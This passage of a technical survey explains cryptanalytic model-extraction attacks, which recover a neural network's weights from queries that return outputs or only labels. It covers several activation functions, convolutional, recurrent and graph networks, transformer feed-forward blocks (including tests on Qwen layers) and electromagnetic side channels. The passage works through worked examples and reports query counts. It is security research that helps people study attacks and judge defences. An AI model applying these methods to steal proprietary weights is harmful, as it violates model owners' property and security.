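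(2, −1, 3 | 0.2, −0.5, 0.75) and (1, 2, 1 | 0.1, 1, 0.25)

If we add t n to the first vector and t′ n to the second, the two vectors imply the same slopes only if t = 2t′, t = −½ t′ and t = 3t′, so both t and t′ must be zero.

Ma and colleagues developed a new signature recovery method that overcomes the constraints, and they tested the attack on several hundred expansive PReLU networks.

### Is a leaky network an easier target?

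In the most direct comparison, Biswas and colleagues adapted Carlini and colleagues' code for extracting ReLU networks from labels alone to a slope of 0.01. They ran it on pairs of networks with the same architecture, one with ReLUs and one with leaky ReLUs. Three pairs classify synthetic clusters of points, and one pair classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the number of neurons whose signatures the code recovered, over eight search seeds for each synthetic-data network and in one run for each CIFAR-10 network.

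| Hidden layers | All layers, ReLU | All layers, leaky | Deepest layer, ReLU | Deepest layer, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-8-8-8 | 20–23 of 32 | 21–25 of 32 | 4–5 of 8 | 2–5 of 8 |
| 16-16-16-8 | 29–31 of 56 | 31–34 of 56 | 0 of 8 | 0–1 of 8 |
| 64-64-64-64 | 131–141 of 256 | 221–229 of 256 | 0 of 64 | 51–57 of 64 |
| 256-256-256-64 (CIFAR-10) | 499 of 832 | 807 of 832 | 0 of 64 | 58 of 64 |

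The attack recovered far more neurons from the leaky networks than from the ReLU networks in the two larger architectures. In the deepest layer of the smallest architecture, it recovered more from the ReLU networks, averaging 4.9 neurons compared with 3.3 for leaky ReLU.

These attacks used more than labels. The code used the gap between logits to detect the boundary, exact gradients to refine boundary points, and hidden activations to sort dual points by neuron. It also used the true weights in place of recovered earlier layers, to set the scale of each signature, and to guide the distance vote. In separate runs without access to the logit gap, the number of recovered neurons in the 64-64-64-64 networks fell from 142 to 24 with ReLUs and from 231 to 88 with leaky ReLUs.

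The code also kept a ReLU signature only if the singular values clearly identified it. For leaky networks, Biswas and colleagues relaxed this test and kept candidates that were close enough to the victim's true weights. An attacker couldn't make that comparison, so might be unable to tell some of the 51 to 57 correct signatures from wrong ones.

The same strict test may partly explain the zeros for ReLU. Biswas and colleagues looked for neurons that were inactive on all of more than 200,000 inputs. They found two in the third layer of the 64-64-64-64 ReLU network, one in the 16-16-16-8 network and none in the smallest. If a third-layer neuron outputs zero at every dual point of a fourth-layer neuron, those points don't constrain the weight between the two neurons. The measurements then leave at least two possible directions, but the test requires exactly one, so the code discards the candidate.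 One inactive neuron could therefore prevent recovery of the whole next layer. Biswas and colleagues consider their counts consistent with this explanation but don't claim to have proved it.

When an inactive ReLU leaves a weight unconstrained, a more flexible attack can omit that weight and recover the rest. The label-only attack of Ito and colleagues recovered nearly every neuron in ReLU networks with six hidden layers, so ReLUs do not in general prevent an attack from reaching a fourth layer.

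The leak helps the attacker recover the next layer's weights, but the attacker can no longer ignore a neuron that is never active. Such a neuron still passes on a hundredth of its value, so it acts like a weaker version of the persistent neurons that Ito and colleagues studied in ReLU networks.

Suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1, 3) on three leaky neurons, and the attacker has missed the third, which is always negative. Two steps along the critical hyperplane change the first two neurons' outputs by (1, 2.03) and (1, 1.97), while the third neuron's input changes by 1 and −1 and its output by 0.01 and −0.01. The best fit to the first two neurons' changes is about (2, −0.9998) instead of (2, −1), an error of 0.004°. In the earlier example with the same weights, a fully persistent neuron caused an error of 17°. The smaller error is harmless for most predictions, but it would carry over into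 later layers. At 7 parts in 100,000, it is also almost 20 times as large as the error at the 18-bit precision that Carlini and colleagues reached for most weights. Cross-layer extraction might recover the missed neuron, since it acts as a linear function, but Ito and colleagues tested that method only on ReLU networks.

A small slope such as 0.01 probably helps the attacker in networks that don't widen, because more weights are visible at each dual point and the sign evidence hardly changes. As slopes approach 1, the bends fade and extraction becomes harder.

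### What fitting to labels can and can't recover

Biswas and colleagues started from the recovered signatures to build a complete copy. They estimated biases from the dual points, trained an output layer on the victim's labels, and searched over the signatures' signs to increase agreement with those labels. They then trained the remaining parameters while holding the directions of the recovered weight vectors fixed.

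The output layer increased agreement with the victim the most. For the leaky 64-64-64-64 network, agreement was 11% before any fitting, 13% after the bias estimates and 100% after the output layer was in place, before the sign search had begun. On the ReLU network of the same size, agreement rose from 14% to 100% at that step, although only 139 of the 256 signatures had been recovered.

Such scores are a poor measure of whether the signs are correct. In 24 runs on the synthetic networks, the distance vote got 69% of the signs right when it had access to the victim's weights. A version that used only recovered layers and an output layer fitted to labels got 836 of 1,810 right (46%), no better than chance. The finished copies from those runs still agreed with the victims on 99.7% of test inputs on average. A neuron with the wrong sign has its kink in the right place and differs from the correct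 one only by a linear term, so a newly trained output layer can often compensate for the error.

Searching for signs by label agreement has the same weakness, since many combinations of signs can produce the same labels on a finite set of inputs. Biswas and colleagues separately tested several search methods on a ReLU network with 256 hidden neurons, starting with half the signs wrong and all other parameters correct. The best method raised the share of correct signs to only 67%.

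The synthetic tasks were also easy to copy. On the two larger architectures, networks trained on labels without any recovered signatures also reached 100% agreement. But on inputs spread more widely than the test data, the copy of the leaky 64-64-64-64 network matched only 28% of the victim's labels, and the network trained without signatures matched 37%.

On CIFAR-10, the recovered signatures improved the copy, which matched the leaky victim on 58% of test images, compared with 53% for a network trained without them. But the copy started with 807 of the victim's 832 weight directions, and on average only 54% of the signs in each layer were correct.

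## Which other activation functions can be extracted?

The attacks so far rely on finding one kink per neuron. Other activation functions have two kinks, have a jump, or are smooth. In the table, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

| Function | Formula | What queries across one neuron show |
|---|---|---|
| HardTanh | t from −1 to 1; −1 below that range and 1 above it | two kinks and two flat ends |
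| Step | 1 if t ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | a jump between two constants |
| ELU | t if t > 0, otherwise α(e^t − 1) | a straight side that meets a curved one |
| SELU | 1.051 t if t > 0, otherwise 1.758 (e^t − 1) | the same, with a kink at the join |
| GELU | t Φ(t) | a curve that straightens on both sides |
| SiLU | t / (1 + e^−t) | the same, but straightening more slowly |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−t) | an S-shaped curve with flat ends |

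Qi and colleagues attacked networks with HardTanh, ELU and Step, both from raw outputs and from labels. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) covers GELU, SiLU, SELU and sigmoid, among others. Shi and Fu (2026) write in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* that the procedures and results of Qi and colleagues depend on the activation function and on what the oracle returns. The shapes of the functions largely explain why.

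### HardTanh: two kinks per neuron

Replace the three ReLUs in g with HardTanh, written H:

h(x) = 2 H(x1 + 2 x2 − 1) − H(x1 − x2) + H(x3 + 10) − 10

Along the line (t, 0, 1), the slope of h changes by −1 at t = −1, by 2 at t = 0, by 1 at t = 1 and by −2 at t = 2. Each neuron produces two changes of equal size and opposite sign, so the kinks at 0 and 2 come from the same neuron. The second differences at t = 0 along the three axes are 2, 4 and 0, which give the signature (1, 2, 0), as before.

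The second kink lets the attacker recover the scale of the weights. A HardTanh neuron's input rises from −1 to 1 between its two kinks. Here x1 rises by 2 over the same stretch, so the first weight is exactly 1. With a ReLU, the attacker could have recovered only the ratios between the weights. The attacker also needs no sign test, because HardTanh has the same sign symmetry as tanh.

The flat ends make extraction harder. The third neuron of h outputs 1 whenever x3 is above −9, so it looks like a constant on ordinary inputs. Far from the origin, nearly every first-layer neuron is on a flat end and the output stops changing. Searching long stretches of a line therefore mostly wastes queries, though it helps with ReLUs.

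A deeper neuron may never reach its kinks, because the values it receives lie between −1 and 1. For example, the input to H(0.3 u + 0.4 v) stays between −0.7 and 0.7. Such a neuron acts as a linear function, so the attacker can recover only its combined effect with the next layer.

When queries return only labels, the decision boundary can still bend at both of a neuron's hyperplanes. For a first-layer neuron, dual points on the two hyperplanes give the distance between the hyperplanes, and therefore the length of the neuron's weight vector. The output is constant wherever every first-layer neuron is on a flat end of its activation function, so there is no decision boundary to follow there.

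### What a Step layer hides

Take a network with two Step neurons:

2 Step(x1 + 2 x2 − 1) − Step(x1 − x2) + 0.5

The network's output is 0.5 when both neurons are off, 2.5 when only the first is on, −0.5 when only the second is on, and 1.5 when both are on. The slope is zero between jumps, so second differences taken there provide no information. The attacker can measure only the location and height of each jump.

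The heights, 2 and −1, are the output weights. To find the hidden weights, the attacker can measure the tilt of each jump surface, as label-only attacks do for a decision boundary. With 784 inputs and 40 halvings per search, this takes about 31,000 queries per neuron. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number doesn't change the network's output, so their scale stays unknown. Reversing their sign doesn't change it either, except for inputs exactly on the hyperplane, if the output weight and constant are adjusted to compensate.

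Labels reveal less about the output weights. The network returns class B only when the second neuron is on and the first is off, so output weights of 5 and −3 would give the same labels as 2 and −1. In a ReLU network, labels can determine the output weights up to a common scale, but here they only limit the weights to a range.

More is lost behind a Step layer, where the next neuron receives only zeros and ones. For two such inputs u and v, Step(u + v − 1.5) and Step(3u + 2v − 4) both return 1 only when u and v are both 1. No query can distinguish the two functions, so the second-layer neuron's signature can't be recovered. This neuron also has no critical hyperplane of its own in the input space, since its output can jump only where a first-layer neuron's output does.

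A Step layer can completely hide the exact weights of the layers after it, but an attacker may still copy the function those weights compute by testing which patterns of zeros and ones switch the later neurons on. This can take many queries, because twenty first-layer neurons can produce about a million patterns and a second-layer neuron may respond to only one of them.

Qi and colleagues say their study is, to their knowledge, the first on extracting Step networks, although Baum and Lang used labels to locate threshold units, which work in the same way.

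### ELU and SELU: one straight side

ELU, the exponential linear unit, usually has α = 1. Its slope is then 1 on both sides of zero, so there is no kink. The second derivative does jump, from 1 just below zero to 0 above it. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron with weights a, bias b and output weight c adds this much curvature to the output in direction v:

c (a·v)² e^(a·x + b) on its negative side, and 0 on its positive side

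Curvature is harder to measure than a kink. Rounding errors are about 10^−16 for an output near 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A step of 10^−3 produces a signal of about 10^−3 at a kink but only about 10^−6 from curvature, so the attacker can measure curvature with about three fewer digits of precision.

The curved side of an ELU, however, reveals both the sign and the scale of the neuron's weights. If only one neuron is negative, the logarithm of the curvature's size is an affine function of x, and its gradient is the weight vector a. Suppose neuron 1 of g were an ELU and the only negative neuron. Reducing x1 by 1 would multiply the curvature by e^−1, which shows that the weight on x1 is 1. If several neurons are negative, their exponentials add up and the attacker has to separate them first.

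SELU, the scaled version of ELU, has a slope of 1.758 just below zero and 1.051 above it, so the second difference at the join is about −0.707 c|a·v|. The ReLU method for signatures also works for SELU if the steps are short enough to keep the effect of the curvature small.

ELU networks are harder to extract when they have deeper layers or when queries return only labels. A second-layer ELU neuron's critical surface is curved wherever an earlier neuron is negative, so tests for points on a common hyperplane hold only approximately. Where the decision boundary crosses an ELU's critical hyperplane, its curvature changes abruptly but its direction does not. An attacker with only labels must therefore measure how the normal turns along the boundary, since comparing one normal on each side isn't enough. Qi and colleagues nevertheless report attacks on ELU that use only labels.

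### Smooth functions and their near-linear zones

In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected kink-based extraction to extend to functions with several sharp bends, but not to smooth ones such as sigmoid. Asselineau and colleagues showed that extraction is possible without a kink. Their attack applies to activations that are almost linear outside a narrow region. It uses higher-order derivatives and compares neighbouring near-linear zones to recover weights and biases.

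GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, quickly approaches a straight line on each side of zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that for negative t, the absolute value of GELU(t) is less than the standard normal density at t, which is 0.0000015 at t = −5. GELU is equally close to the line t at t = 5 because GELU(t) − GELU(−t) = t, an identity that also appears in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). SiLU, the sigmoid linear unit, doesn't get as close to zero until about t = −16.

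Suppose we replace the three ReLUs in g with GELUs. At (43, −16, 1) and (39, −24, 1), the inputs to neuron 1 are 10 and −10, while the inputs to the other neurons are large and positive, where GELU is nearly linear. The gradients at these points are almost exactly (1, 5, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Their difference is (2, 4, 0), a multiple of neuron 1's signature, just as for a ReLU. The points have to be far from the origin because the curved bands of neurons 1 and 2 overlap closer to it.

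Second derivatives give the signature from inside the band. At the midpoint, (41, −20, 1), only neuron 1 contributes noticeable curvature, and the second derivatives of g form the matrix

1.6 × [ (1, 2, 0), (2, 4, 0), (0, 0, 0) ]

Each nonzero row is a multiple of the signature, including the relative signs.

Asselineau and colleagues found that signatures are easier to recover for several activations than for ReLU. The example suggests one reason. An attacker has to locate a ReLU's kink precisely before measuring across it, but can measure a GELU's curvature anywhere in a band except where it is zero. GELU's second derivative is (2 − t²) φ(t), where φ is the normal density, so the curvature is zero at t = ±√2. The distance between these two zeros on a line gives the scale of the weights.

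*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) classifies GELU and SiLU as t/2 plus an even function, so second derivatives can't determine such a neuron's sign, just as second differences can't for a ReLU. Asselineau and colleagues call these functions affine-symmetric and analyse the resulting ambiguity. In the example, the system-of-equations method for ReLUs determines the sign. Neuron 1 has coefficient 2 at the first point and 0 at the second, so the first point is on its positive side.

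Sigmoid is flat at both ends, so neighbouring zones have the same gradient and differ only in height. The signature therefore has to come from derivatives inside the band between them. The sign doesn't matter, because sigmoid is ½ plus an odd function, so the next layer can absorb a reversal.

In deep networks, an attacker can reach the near-linear zones of some activation functions more easily than others. Larger inputs push first-layer GELUs out of their curved bands, and their large outputs can do the same to later layers. A sigmoid outputs only numbers between 0 and 1, so a later neuron with small weights may never leave its curved band. A normalisation layer would also undo the attacker's scaling.

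### Identifying an unknown activation

Attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the activation function. *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024) defends this assumption on the grounds that many companies and researchers publish their architectures and keep only the weights secret. Keeping the architecture secret as well would not necessarily help. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) showed that a sequence of queries can expose hidden attributes of a network, and Asselineau and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify undisclosed activation functions.

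This is plausible because part of the shape of a neuron's curvature doesn't depend on the weights. Along a line that crosses a single GELU's band, the second derivative peaks in the middle and dips on each side to −14% of the peak. For SiLU, the dips reach only −7%. A sigmoid's curvature has opposite signs on the two sides of the centre, and an ELU's curvature grows exponentially and then drops abruptly to zero. Rescaling a neuron stretches these profiles and changes their height, but not the percentages. The attacker needs a line on which the other neurons are nearly linear, or some way to subtract their curvature.

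### Smooth activations inside transformers

GELU and SiLU are common in the feed-forward blocks of transformers, the networks behind most language models. Two papers from August 2026 extract such blocks through their curvature, but in both, the attacker chooses the block's input and reads its output directly, neither of which someone using the whole model can do.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attack blocks with one hidden layer. Each output's matrix of second derivatives is a weighted sum of matrices w wᵀ, one for each hidden neuron's weight vector w. Different outputs combine the same matrices in different proportions, so the attacker can look for one set of directions that fits every output, without needing a zone where only one neuron is curved.

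On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they made 8,193 queries around a single input and computed 16 mixtures from the answers. The recovered directions had an average cosine of 0.92 with the true ones for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, or angles of about 23° and 20°. This is coarse compared with the attacks on ReLU networks, but it was accurate enough to make a useful copy. After they held these directions fixed and fitted the block's other parameters, the classifier with the substitute block matched more than 92% of the original's predictions.

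Shi and Fu attack gated blocks, which many modern language models use. Each hidden unit multiplies SiLU(p) or GELU(p) by a second value q, where p and q are weighted sums of the inputs without biases. Reversing the input reverses both sums. For SiLU, the unit's responses at x and −x therefore have these sums and differences, up to its output weights:

response at x + response at −x = p q

response at x − response at −x = p q tanh(p/2)

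Reversing the sign of p changes the first quantity but not the second. After using second derivatives to find candidate directions, the attacker can therefore fit the sizes of the weights from the differences and find the signs from the sums.

High-precision tests on six layers of the language model Qwen covered all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs. The copies' median relative errors were between 4 × 10^−8 and 9 × 10^−6. When the blocks ran in lower-precision formats, the median errors rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no test reproduced every stored weight. The attacker knew the activation function and how the block implements it. Shi and Fu say that inferring a block's responses from the whole model's output is an unsolved problem.

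### Would mixing activations protect a network?

Qi and colleagues explore how composite or mixed activation functions might make networks more secure. For example, an owner could give neurons in the same layer different functions, or build one function from several. Asselineau and colleagues conclude that neither keeping the activation function secret nor using a smooth one protects a network effectively. Both can be right, because a mixture might be hard to attack even if the owner published it.

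A simple mixture of ReLUs and GELUs offers little protection against raw-output queries. Suppose neuron 2 of g becomes a GELU and the others remain ReLUs. At the critical point (1, 0, 1), the second difference along the first axis should be 2. The GELU's curvature changes it to about 1.976 with a step of 0.1 and 1.9998 with a step of 0.001. The kink is still easy to detect because the GELU's contribution shrinks with the step, while the kink's stays the same.

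Mixing activation functions also gives the attacker few extra possibilities to test if they can examine neurons one at a time. For 20 neurons and three candidate functions, 60 tests are enough, compared with 3.5 billion combinations if the attacker could check only the whole layer at once. The owner would therefore have to make the neurons hard to isolate, and varying their functions doesn't do this by itself.

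Some activation functions would protect the weights better. A full layer of Steps hides the exact weights after it, but ordinary gradient training can't adjust the weights before it because the slope is zero. A function that never settles into near-linear behaviour, such as a sine, falls outside the class that Asselineau and colleagues attack. The factorisation used by Hasan and Vassilev doesn't rely on near-linear zones and might still work, but they tested it only on GELU and SiLU. Composites with extra kinks could help the attacker, since the spacing between a neuron's kinks reveals its scale, as with HardTanh.

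Cryptography Research Inc. nevertheless applied for a patent in August 2024 on protecting networks by obfuscating their activation functions, according to Prosecution Insights' *Protection of Neural Networks by Obfuscation of Activation Functions*.

### Which combinations have attacks?

The evidence on smooth activation functions comes from attacks that use the network's numeric outputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the work on other activation functions under raw-output attacks.

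In the table, "end to end" means an attack recovered complete networks using only queries. "With aids" means it used inside information or direct access to a hidden block. "Reported" means a paper reports an attack in that setting, whether or not every step used only queries.

| Activation | Raw outputs | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | end to end | end to end |
| Leaky ReLU | reported | reported; also with aids |
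| PReLU | end to end | reported |
| HardTanh | reported | reported |
| Step | reported | reported |
| ELU | reported | reported |
| SELU | reported | not shown |
| GELU, SiLU | reported; single blocks with aids | not shown |
| Sigmoid | reported | not shown |

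## Do the attacks work on convolutional, recurrent and graph networks?

Apart from isolated transformer blocks, the attacks so far target fully connected networks. Convolutional, recurrent and graph networks with ReLUs are also piecewise linear, so they have the same kind of kinks. They reuse the same weights in many places, so an attacker has fewer parameters to find but must work out where in the network each measurement came from.

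### A convolution as a fully connected layer

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, across an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath, sums the products and adds a bias. With four inputs in a row, the kernel (1, 2) and the bias −1, the neurons receive

x1 + 2 x2 − 1, x2 + 2 x3 − 1 and x3 + 2 x4 − 1

A convolutional layer that applies the filter (1, 2) to four inputs, with stride 1 and no padding, is a fully connected layer whose weight matrix has the rows (1, 2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2). Half of the twelve entries are zero, and the rest are either 1 or 2.

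The saving is much larger for images. LeNet-5 is a digit classifier from 1998, and modern versions of it use ReLUs and max pooling. Its first layer has 1,024 inputs and 4,704 neurons, so the full weight matrix has 4.8 million entries, but six kernels of 25 weights each, 150 numbers in all, determine every entry.

### What sharing saves

Suppose the three neurons above feed a classifier that returns only the sign of

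q(x) = 2 ReLU(x1 + 2 x2 − 1) + ReLU(x2 + 2 x3 − 1) − ReLU(x3 + 2 x4 − 1) + 1

The point (1, 0, 1, 1) is a dual point of neuron 1. From labels, the attacker can learn the directions of the normals on its two sides but not their lengths, and might record them as (0, 1, 1, −2) and (1, 2.5, 0.5, −1). In a fully connected network, the attacker would need another dual point of the same neuron to find their relative lengths. Here, neuron 1 doesn't use x3 or x4, so the two normals must agree in those entries when scaled correctly. Doubling the second gives (2, 5, 1, −2), and the difference is (2, 4, 0, 0), a multiple of the kernel, so this one dual point gives the weights of all three neurons up to scale.

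In deeper layers, inactive neurons hide some of the kernel's entries, so the attacker usually has to combine several points, which can come from any position of the filter. Chen, Tang and colleagues give the example of a layer with 36 neurons and max pooling, which has 90 kinds of dual point. An attacker who combines only points of the same kind might have to collect 91 to find a pair. If the attacker groups points by kernel instead, every point in a group adds equations for the same unknown weights. The pattern of zeros shows which position each point belongs to.

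Weight sharing also reduces the number of signs an attacker has to recover. LeNet-5's first layer has more neurons than inputs, so an attacker can't use sign tests that require controlling each of its 4,704 neurons separately. But all the neurons of one filter have the same sign, so the six filters have only 64 possible sign combinations. The 16 filters in the second layer have 65,536.

### Max pooling hides kinks and creates new ones

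Most convolutional networks shrink their intermediate images by pooling, which replaces each small window of values with a single number. Average pooling is linear, so it adds no kinks. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, which causes two problems that Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to solve in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*.

Let u = x1 + 2 x2 − 1 and v = x2 + 2 x3 − 1, and suppose the network passes on only the larger of ReLU(u) and ReLU(v). If u crosses zero while v is 3, the result stays at 3 and the kink is hidden. A new kink appears where u and v are equal and positive. As the maximum switches from one to the other, the slope changes by

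(1, 2, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 2, 0) = (1, 1, −2, 0)

For an unknown kernel (k1, k2), the change would be a multiple of (k1, k2 − k1, −k2, 0), so k2 must be twice k1. The tie therefore determines the kernel up to scale, but not the bias, which is the same on both sides and cancels.

The attacker gets the bias from a ReLU kink that pooling leaves visible, such as the one at (1, 0, 0, 0), where u = 0 and v = −1. This kink also determines the sign, because with the wrong sign v would be 1 there and pooling would hide the kink.

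In their experiments, Chen, Tang and colleagues found that ties were more common than visible ReLU kinks and gave more accurate kernels with fewer queries. They recover the weights from ties and need only one or a few ReLU kinks to recover the bias. If even one kink is hard to find, they use the recovered kernel to decide where to search.

In *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) treat max pooling as an extension of ReLU, which already takes the larger of a value and zero. They assign a critical point to a layer by looking at which part of the image can influence it. This is much more efficient than treating the network as a large, sparse fully connected one. They tested the method on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using numeric outputs.

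The number of different kinks is still large. LeNet-5's first layer has 1,176 pooling windows of four neurons, and each window has six pairs whose values can tie. Together with the 4,704 ReLUs, these pairs give 11,760 different kinks from six filters.

### How much of a convolutional network can an attacker recover?

Two label-only attacks from 2026 handle average pooling. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe theirs as the first systematic method for recovering all of a convolutional network's parameters from labels. It covers one- and two-dimensional inputs, several filters and several channels (the separate images, such as red, green and blue, that a layer reads or produces). The worst relative error was 2^−17.75, or about 5 parts in a million.

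In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) find each filter's signature from dual points, then search for the right combination of signs. In tests, their copies of several networks trained on digits or CIFAR-10 matched all the originals' labels. Copies of watermarked networks also kept the behaviour an owner would use to identify them.

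Max pooling was an open problem for label-only attacks until Chen, Tang and colleagues combined ties with their fast sorting method. The table compares their results, from raw outputs and from labels, with the figures they report for the attack by Sun and colleagues.

| Attack | Answers | Pooling | Part recovered | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | raw outputs | max | two convolutional layers, one filter each | 34,000 | 2^−34.7 |
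| Chen, Tang and colleagues | raw outputs | max | both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 164 million | 2^−27.3 |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | raw outputs | max | all of a reduced LeNet-5 | 211 million | 2^−27.1 |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | labels | max | two convolutional layers, one filter each | 342 million | 2^−38.7 |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | labels | max | both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 2^−36.2 |
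| Sun and colleagues | labels | average | second convolutional layer of LeNet-5 | 5.4 billion | 2^−17.8 |

Using labels instead of raw outputs multiplied the number of queries by about 10,000 for the network with single filters, but by only 13 for LeNet-5. The label-only attack on LeNet-5 took 12.7 hours, while the attack by Sun and colleagues took 191 hours for one layer. The pooling differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sorting method. Chen, Tang and colleagues say the method of Sun and colleagues groups dual points by neuron, but Sun and colleagues say it groups them by kernel.

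The papers differ in how much of the network they claim to recover. Sun and colleagues claim to recover all the parameters and report a numerical error. Li, Gong and colleagues call their attack end-to-end, but its sign search relies on a "retained-candidate assumption", which presumably means that the correct combination stays among those the search keeps. Their perfect score measures agreement on labels, not the accuracy of the weights. The label-only results for max pooling cover the convolutional layers but not the fully connected layers after them.

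The fully connected layers at the end of a network can be harder to extract than the convolutional layers. Chen, Tang and colleagues used raw outputs to completely extract a reduced LeNet-5, which has one hidden fully connected layer of 20 neurons. The standard LeNet-5 has two, with 120 and 84 neurons. On that version, they recovered all the convolutional weights but only 93.33% of the weights in the 120-neuron layer, the equivalent of 112 neurons. Dead and persistent neurons accounted for the rest.

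### Reading the architecture from the weights

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, which in a convolutional network includes the size of each kernel, how far it moves at each step and how the pooling works. Liu, Ma and colleagues showed that the recovered weight vectors give this information away:

- The nonzero entries from a ReLU kink form a square the size of the kernel.
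- The distances between such squares are multiples of the kernel's step.
- Squares cut off at the image's edge show that the layer adds a border of zeros.
- The number of different kernels is the number of filters.
- Ties reveal max pooling, and the largest distance between tied positions gives the window size.
- Average pooling leaves blocks of equal weights in the next layer.

To test this, they built a digit classifier with three convolutional layers that differed in kernel step, border or type of pooling. With 700 critical points per layer, they identified every setting correctly. The attacker needed to know only the numbers of inputs and outputs in advance. The method also works when the network returns only labels, because dual points give the same weight vectors. It applies to networks with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and needs no queries beyond those already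 used to recover the weights.

### Recurrent networks: the same weights at every step

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector of hidden values, h, as its memory. At step t, a simple ReLU version computes

h_t = ReLU(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

A recurrent network applies the same weights W and U and bias b at every step. Unrolled over a sequence of 1,024 items, it becomes a network 1,024 layers deep, far deeper than any that attackers have extracted layer by layer.

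In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) avoid this depth by controlling the inputs. For example, if an attacker changes only the last two items in a sequence, the earlier hidden values stay fixed. The output then depends on x_(T−1) and x_T through only two hidden layers, however long the sequence is. Wei and colleagues construct equivalent networks whose depth depends only on the number of recurrent layers.

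Reusing the weights creates a new problem of order and scale. Suppose a neuron's input weights are (1, 2). The attacker might recover them as (2, 4) from the second-to-last step and as (3, 6) from the last. In an ordinary network, the next layer's weights would compensate. In a recurrent copy, the hidden values go back into the same weights, so the scales have to match. Otherwise, a neuron's connection to itself is 1.5 times too strong. If the neuron stays active for 20 steps, an input's influence through that connection becomes about 3,300 times too large.

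Let M1 and M2 be the matrices that reorder and rescale the hidden values at the two steps. The attacker recovers M2 U M1⁻¹, but a working copy needs M U M⁻¹, with the same M on both sides. The attacker can align M1 and M2 using the input weights. Here, (2, 4) and (3, 6) point in the same direction, so they belong to the same neuron, and their ratio gives the correction.

Networks with several recurrent layers are harder because an upper layer receives signals from both the layer below and its own previous step. Wei and colleagues use the input weights they already recovered to work out the rest, and add a separate method for neurons that are otherwise hard to recover. They extracted five architectures with up to three recurrent layers, from raw outputs and from labels. In another test with raw outputs, they increased the sequence length from 20 to 1,024 without changing the victim's parameters.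 The attack covers ReLU networks. Common gated designs such as the LSTM aren't piecewise linear, because they use sigmoid and tanh functions and multiply hidden values together.

### Graph networks: answers that depend on neighbours

A graph neural network classifies items, called nodes, that have links between them, such as research papers that cite one another. In each layer, a node mixes its own numbers with its neighbours', a step known as message passing. Take two linked nodes with inputs (x1, x2) and (y1, y2), and suppose each node's mixture is ¾ its own input and ¼ the other's. A neuron with weights (1, 2) and bias −1 then receives

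- at the first node: ¾ (x1 + 2 x2) + ¼ (y1 + 2 y2) − 1
- at the second node: ¼ (x1 + 2 x2) + ¾ (y1 + 2 y2) − 1

Changing x1 affects both nodes. After another round of mixing, the first node's label depends on both hidden values, so its decision boundary can bend at two different hyperplanes of the same neuron.

The signature at the first node is (¾, 1½, ¼, ½). The attacker can read from it that the weights are in the ratio 1:2 and the mixing factors 3:1. But doubling the weights and halving the mixing factors gives the same signature, as does negating both. This adds to the usual uncertainty about the neuron's sign and scale.

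In *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) control the mixing by always querying two nodes in a fixed order. They recover signatures from dual points and find signs with a test much like the distance vote. They also prove that the unknown scale factors pass through the recovered layers and cancel at the output, so the attacker doesn't have to find them.

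They tested the attack on networks with up to 10,660 parameters that classify papers in a citation graph. The attack took 48.68 million node queries, and the copies gave the same label as the victim on all 8,171 nodes tested. An attacker would need similar control over pairs of nodes in a real service, but the service may accept new items only as part of a large existing graph.

### Adding physical measurements

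An attacker who has the device can observe more than its outputs. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, measured a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions while it ran a network. By sorting these recordings into groups, they could tell whether a ReLU was active. The attacker can then find a neuron's critical points directly, even when those points don't affect the label, and extract the network one linear piece at a time.

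Coqueret and colleagues applied this approach to a shortened version of MobileNetv1, an image classifier for small devices. Its depthwise separable convolutions filter each channel separately before combining them. The copy gave the same label as the original on 88.4% of inputs, compared with 93.2% for a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters. They also used the copies to craft inputs that cause misclassification, and more than 95% of these worked on the originals. The method removes some limits of query attacks and needs no training data, but the attacker must know the architecture and have physical access.

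### Residual connections, normalisation and attention

None of these papers reports a query-only attack on a complete network with residual connections, normalisation layers or attention, though other papers may. Each of these features poses a different problem for an attack.

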